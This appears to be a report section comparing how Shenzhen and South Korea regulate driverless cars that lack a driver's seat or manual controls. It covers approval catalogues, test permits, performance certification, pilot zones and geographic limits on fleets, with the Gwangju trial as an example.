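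## China and South Korea: rules that name cars without a driver's seat

South Korea and the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen have rules that explicitly cover cars without a driver's seat. Britain's approval rules don't yet provide for such cars, and the United States requires an exemption for them. Companies in Shenzhen and South Korea don't have to argue about whether a pedal rule covers their cars, but they still have to find out where the cars may drive, how many they may run and who may buy them.

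### Shenzhen's rule before and after July 2026

Shenzhen's regulation on "intelligent connected vehicles", the Chinese term for cars that can drive themselves, took effect on 1 August 2022. It sorts them into three classes. Conditionally automated cars need a driver ready to take over, highly automated cars can do all of the driving within set conditions, and fully automated cars can drive anywhere a person could. City legislators rewrote the article on manual controls in May 2026, and the city government published the new text in its gazette (深圳市人民政府, 2026).

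| Class | Under the 2022 text | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally automated | Must have manual controls and a driver | The same |
| Highly automated | Must have manual controls and a driver | Needs no driver, but must have manual controls unless it is of a special type or has a special use |
| Fully automated | May lack both | May lack both |

For nearly four years, the 2022 permission covered no car that anyone could build, because it applied only to fully automated cars. The city justice bureau's translation, *Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (深圳市司法局, 2024), defines these as cars that can drive themselves on "all kinds of roads". No robotaxi fits that definition, because each one drives only within its ODD. A robotaxi would have counted as highly automated, a class that required both manual controls and a driver.

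The amendment lets a registered robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel run with nobody in the driver's seat. A robotaxi without manual controls still has to count as a special type or use, and the regulation doesn't define either. A vehicle built only to carry passengers might qualify, but a company would have to ask the city. The legislators also replaced their own definitions of the three classes with the national ones. China's 2021 classification standard limits the top class to cars that can drive in any conditions, so robotaxis still can't qualify for it.

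Whatever its class or equipment, a driverless car may use only the areas and roads that Shenzhen's traffic police designate.

### From a trial to a registered car

China requires approval before sale. The industry ministry keeps a national catalogue of approved models, and Shenzhen's regulation created a second catalogue for automated cars that meet the city's own standards. A model needs to be in only one of them to be sold and registered in Shenzhen. The local route works as follows:

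1. The maker applies to the city's industry bureau, which reviews the documents and has a recognised laboratory test the car.
2. If the car passes, the bureau lists the model. It can restrict where people use it and for what purposes.
3. The owner registers each car with the traffic police. The car must send safety data to a government monitoring platform, and a passenger car needs three kinds of insurance, including cover for the people inside.
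4. A company that wants to run a transport business obtains an operating permit for itself and a certificate for each car from the transport bureau.

The city can confiscate unlisted cars and fine the seller three to five times their value. Tesla therefore couldn't have launched the Cybercab there on its own certification alone. The maker of a locally listed car must also notify the city of updates to its driving software. Every automated car needs an outside light that is on while the software is driving, whereas NHTSA proposes to make such lights optional.

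China has been slower to admit automated cars to its national catalogue. In November 2023, four ministries started a pilot to admit conditionally and highly automated models and allow them on a limited set of roads. The first approvals, in December 2025, went to two conditionally automated cars, which need a driver. China is also writing a national rule based on the UN's draft global regulation.

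Companies without an approved model can run cars as trials. National rules issued by three ministries in 2021 cover two stages, road tests and then "demonstrations", in which the cars carry people or goods. Cities have added their own stages. Xiamen's draft rules, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (厦门市工信局, 2026), have a third stage for commercial trips. Shenzhen's draft guidelines, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用开放道路技术指引（试行）（征求意见稿）* (深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用联席工作小组), would take a company through ordinary tests, ordinary demonstrations, driverless tests and driverless demonstrations, and would handle commercial pilots separately. During tests and demonstrations in Shenzhen, the cars carry temporary plates, and the company must warn passengers of the risks in writing.

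By 2024, Chinese cities had opened about 9,800 km of roads to cars with no staff inside and issued more than 710 licences for them, according to Shenzhen's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) in *《深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）》的编制说明*. The bureau wrote that the trend was strongest in Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan, and proposed borrowing from other cities' rules. Shenzhen then published a draft to support fully driverless testing, according to *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing* (Greg, October 2025). Shenzhen's clause about cars without manual controls had evidently not put the city ahead in driverless service.

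Goods vehicles get simpler treatment in China, as Nuro's did in the United States. A draft regulation from Shantou, another city in the same province, has a separate category for slow electric vehicles that have no driver's seat, cab or driver and that deliver parcels, clean streets or patrol (汕头市人民政府's *汕头经济特区智能网联车辆测试与应用促进条例（征求意见稿）*).

### Baidu's removable steering wheel

Baidu, the internet company that runs China's Apollo Go robotaxis, designed its sixth-generation car, the RT6, around this uncertainty. It presented the car in 2022 with a steering wheel that it could remove once the rules allowed. The cars it put into service in Wuhan two years later still had the wheel.

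Keeping the driver's seat and steering wheel makes sense given how Chinese cities arrange their trials. In the early stages, someone who can take over rides in the car, and a car without a driver's seat has no place for that person. Zoox has the same problem in California and needs conventional cars for that stage, whereas Baidu can use one model for every stage. But Baidu has to design the cabin around a seat and a wheel that nobody will eventually use, and pay for them in every car.

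The RT6's steering wheel also helps Baidu abroad. Baidu has started trials of the car in London with the ride-hailing company Freenow and is aiming for commercial service in 2027, according to *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* (설, 2026). Britain is unlikely to approve a car without manual controls for ordinary use by then.

However, a removable wheel would probably not let a company avoid review under an approval system. The laboratory tests and the authority lists a particular design, so Baidu would presumably need a new review before it ran a registered RT6 without the wheel. NHTSA raised a similar question when it asked Tesla whether the Cybercab's certification relied on removable controls.

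### South Korea's three kinds of test permit

Under South Korea's *Motor Vehicle Management Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2018), carmakers certify their own ordinary cars, as they do in the United States. To test an automated vehicle on public roads, a company needs a temporary operating permit from the transport ministry. When the ministry introduced the permit in February 2016, it was valid on one stretch of expressway and five of national road. That November the ministry extended it to the whole country, apart from places such as school zones (김, 민 and 김, *자율주행자동차의 임시운행 허가제도 데이터 현황과 개선방향*, 2024). A permit lasts up to five years, and a vehicle with one doesn't need ordinary registration. About 434 vehicles had received permits by April 2024 (Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research, *South Korea*, 2024).

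In November 2020 the ministry gave notice that it would extend the permit to shuttles without a driver's seat and to delivery robots with nobody aboard, according to Asia Economy's *The Era of Autonomous Driving Comes to Korea*. Since then it has divided vehicles into those with a driver's seat, those without one and those that carry nobody.

Roii, a shuttle built by the Korean start-up Autonomous A2Z, belongs to the second type and has no driver's seat or steering wheel. In September 2025 it began carrying passengers for free along the Cheonggyecheon stream in central Seoul, on a temporary permit and with a safety attendant aboard. In November 2026 the company took it to Japan, where it runs three times each weekday on a 1.8 km route through a hot-spring town, again with a safety driver (김 (2026), in *오토노머스에이투지 자율주행차, 일본 도로 첫 운행*).

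Having a category of its own doesn't mean that such a vehicle gets equal treatment. The transport ministry, 국토교통부, in *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026), listed the rules that it thought were holding the industry back:

- A faster procedure for permits covers only vehicles with a steering wheel.
- A person has to drive in school zones and other protected areas, so a car can't cross a whole city with nobody aboard.
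- Anyone controlling a car remotely must be within six metres of it.
- Passenger operators must assign a transport worker and look after fares and seat belts, duties written for a bus or taxi with a driver.

The six-metre rule was meant for remote parking. In March 2026, industry representatives told The Asia Business Daily, for its article *The System Exists, but Cars Can't Be Sold*, that changing the rule was their most urgent request. They want staff in a control centre to be able to drive a car out of trouble. NHTSA and the EU also restrict remote driving, but NHTSA let Zoox's staff recover a stranded car that way.

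South Korea issued its first permit for a car with an empty driver's seat in June 2024, eight years after the permit system began, and the car still had its manual controls. The Korea Times' *Fully autonomous vehicles to debut on Seoul roads for 1st time* (2024) reported that its first run would be in October at the earliest. The car was a converted Genesis GV80, an ordinary SUV, with a top speed of 50 km/h and a 3.2 km loop in western Seoul (Daum's *Self-driving passenger car to be piloted for first time in Korea*).

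### Selling a driverless vehicle before the standards exist

Temporary permits are for trials, so makers with a finished vehicle needed another form of approval. South Korea's parliament created one by amending the law on commercialising automated vehicles, with effect from 20 March 2025. The government can now certify a driverless vehicle's performance before writing full safety standards for that kind of vehicle.

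Approval in South Korea takes two steps. The maker first has the vehicle certified, which covers its structure, equipment, specifications and performance, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. The buyer then needs permission to operate it, called "approval of conformity" in the English text of the Act from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (2024). The ministry can revoke either the certification or the permission, and the maker remains responsible for correcting defects. The decree that set up the licensing procedure took effect on 30 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Enforcement Decree enabling licensing procedures for commercial deployment* (2025).

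Only government bodies and passenger or freight operators may buy a certified vehicle, as Autonomous a2z (2025) explained in a presentation. Private customers can't, whereas Tesla has begun selling the Cybercab to selected American customers. The restriction makes sense because a professionally run fleet's advantages over private ownership matter more when the government certifies vehicles without settled standards.

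Autonomous A2Z aimed to have Roii certified in the first quarter of 2026, which would have opened the way to selling it to transport operators, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous A2Z to Sell World's First Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Next Year*. (A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set limits.) But in March 2026 companies told the newspaper that certification alone would not create a market. A maker also has to meet the standards of the trade and environment ministries and get police approval. Spread over a handful of vehicles, those costs raise the price of each to several hundred million won, or hundreds of thousands of dollars. South Korea was also early to write standards for conditionally automated cars, but six years later makers had sold almost none.

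Seoul may provide some of the missing demand. In October 2026 it agreed with Hyundai and the city's bus companies to introduce 500 automated buses by 2030 (김, 2026, *서울시, 2030년까지 '자율 주행 버스' 500대 도입*). Hyundai will develop the buses over the next two years, and the city intends to put them through performance certification.

The Act separately lets companies obtain permits to charge fares for rides in automated vehicles inside designated pilot zones, where the government can also waive vehicle safety standards. In Hadong, a rural county, one of Autonomous A2Z's conventional buses makes 12 paid trips a day around a 6.7 km loop. South Korea had 55 pilot zones by December 2025, up from six in 2020, and they include the entire expressway network. The minister has designated these zones at the request of local governments, but an amendment that parliament passed in August 2026 lets local governments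 designate them themselves from three months after promulgation (Financial News' *Local Governments to Gain Authority Over Autonomous Driving Pilot Zones* (2026)).

### Limits that do the work of a cap

| | Shenzhen, registered car | South Korea, trials in pilot zones | South Korea, certified vehicle | US commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it lack manual controls? | Yes, if fully automated or of a special type or use | Yes, as a separate permit type | Certification doesn't depend on meeting the full safety standards | Yes, once NHTSA waives each standard it breaches |
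| Limit on numbers | None in the regulation | None in the Act | None in the Act | 2,500 in any 12 months |
| Limit on place | Roads that the traffic police designate | The zone | Set by the approval to operate | Set by the Operational Authorization |
| Who may run it | A licensed transport company, for paid service | The permit holder | Government bodies and transport operators | The company that holds the exemption |

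A written category gives a company some of the certainty that GM lacked with the Origin. A company that builds a shuttle for South Korea knows that the ministry has a type of permit for it, and any dispute will be about whether that shuttle is safe enough. Shenzhen offers less certainty, because approval depends on what the city accepts as a special type or use.

Neither China nor South Korea sets an annual limit on vehicles in its law, but limits on where vehicles can operate can restrict a fleet just as much. South Korea had opened only 114 square kilometres to automated vehicles by August 2026, compared with 3,000 in Wuhan and 647 in California, according to Financial News' *South Korea's autonomous driving testbed is one-26th the size of Wuhan's* (2026). The South Korean area is split into 55 zones averaging about two square kilometres each, which is enough for a shuttle route but hardly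 for a taxi service. Most local governments there also allow trials only outside rush hour. Korean automated vehicles had driven about 13 million km in total, a twelfth of Waymo's distance.

*The System Exists, but Cars Can't Be Sold* reports that some people in the Korean industry would prefer the American system. They want the government to exempt a fixed number of vehicles from existing rules nationwide, then refine those rules using accident data. American companies regard the cap of 2,500 as an obstacle to mass production, but it would be generous for a start-up that has built a few dozen shuttles. A cap on numbers restricts a company only after it has built a large fleet, while a limit on where its vehicles can operate restricts it from the first day. Limiting the area protects more people from an unproven vehicle, but it also prevents the company from collecting the mileage it needs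 to prove the vehicle.

In April 2026 the ministry responded by designating a much larger zone, the whole of Gwangju, a city of more than 1.3 million people. The figure of 114 square kilometres evidently excludes it. The ministry directly controls the number of cars in the city. It planned to choose about three companies and divide 200 cars among them, and it can take cars back from a company that performs poorly. The 200 cars are 8% of what one company could deploy in a year under an American exemption.

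The Gwangju trial began on 30 November. Ko (2026) reported in *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* that the government expects 120 cars by the end of the year and all 200 by January, with safety drivers aboard through the first half of 2027. Under the ministry's plan, the safety driver moves to the front passenger seat in the second stage and leaves the car in the third. The head of the ministry's automated-driving policy team said in August that he hoped cars would run there with nobody aboard to supervise them by the end of 2027 or early 2028.
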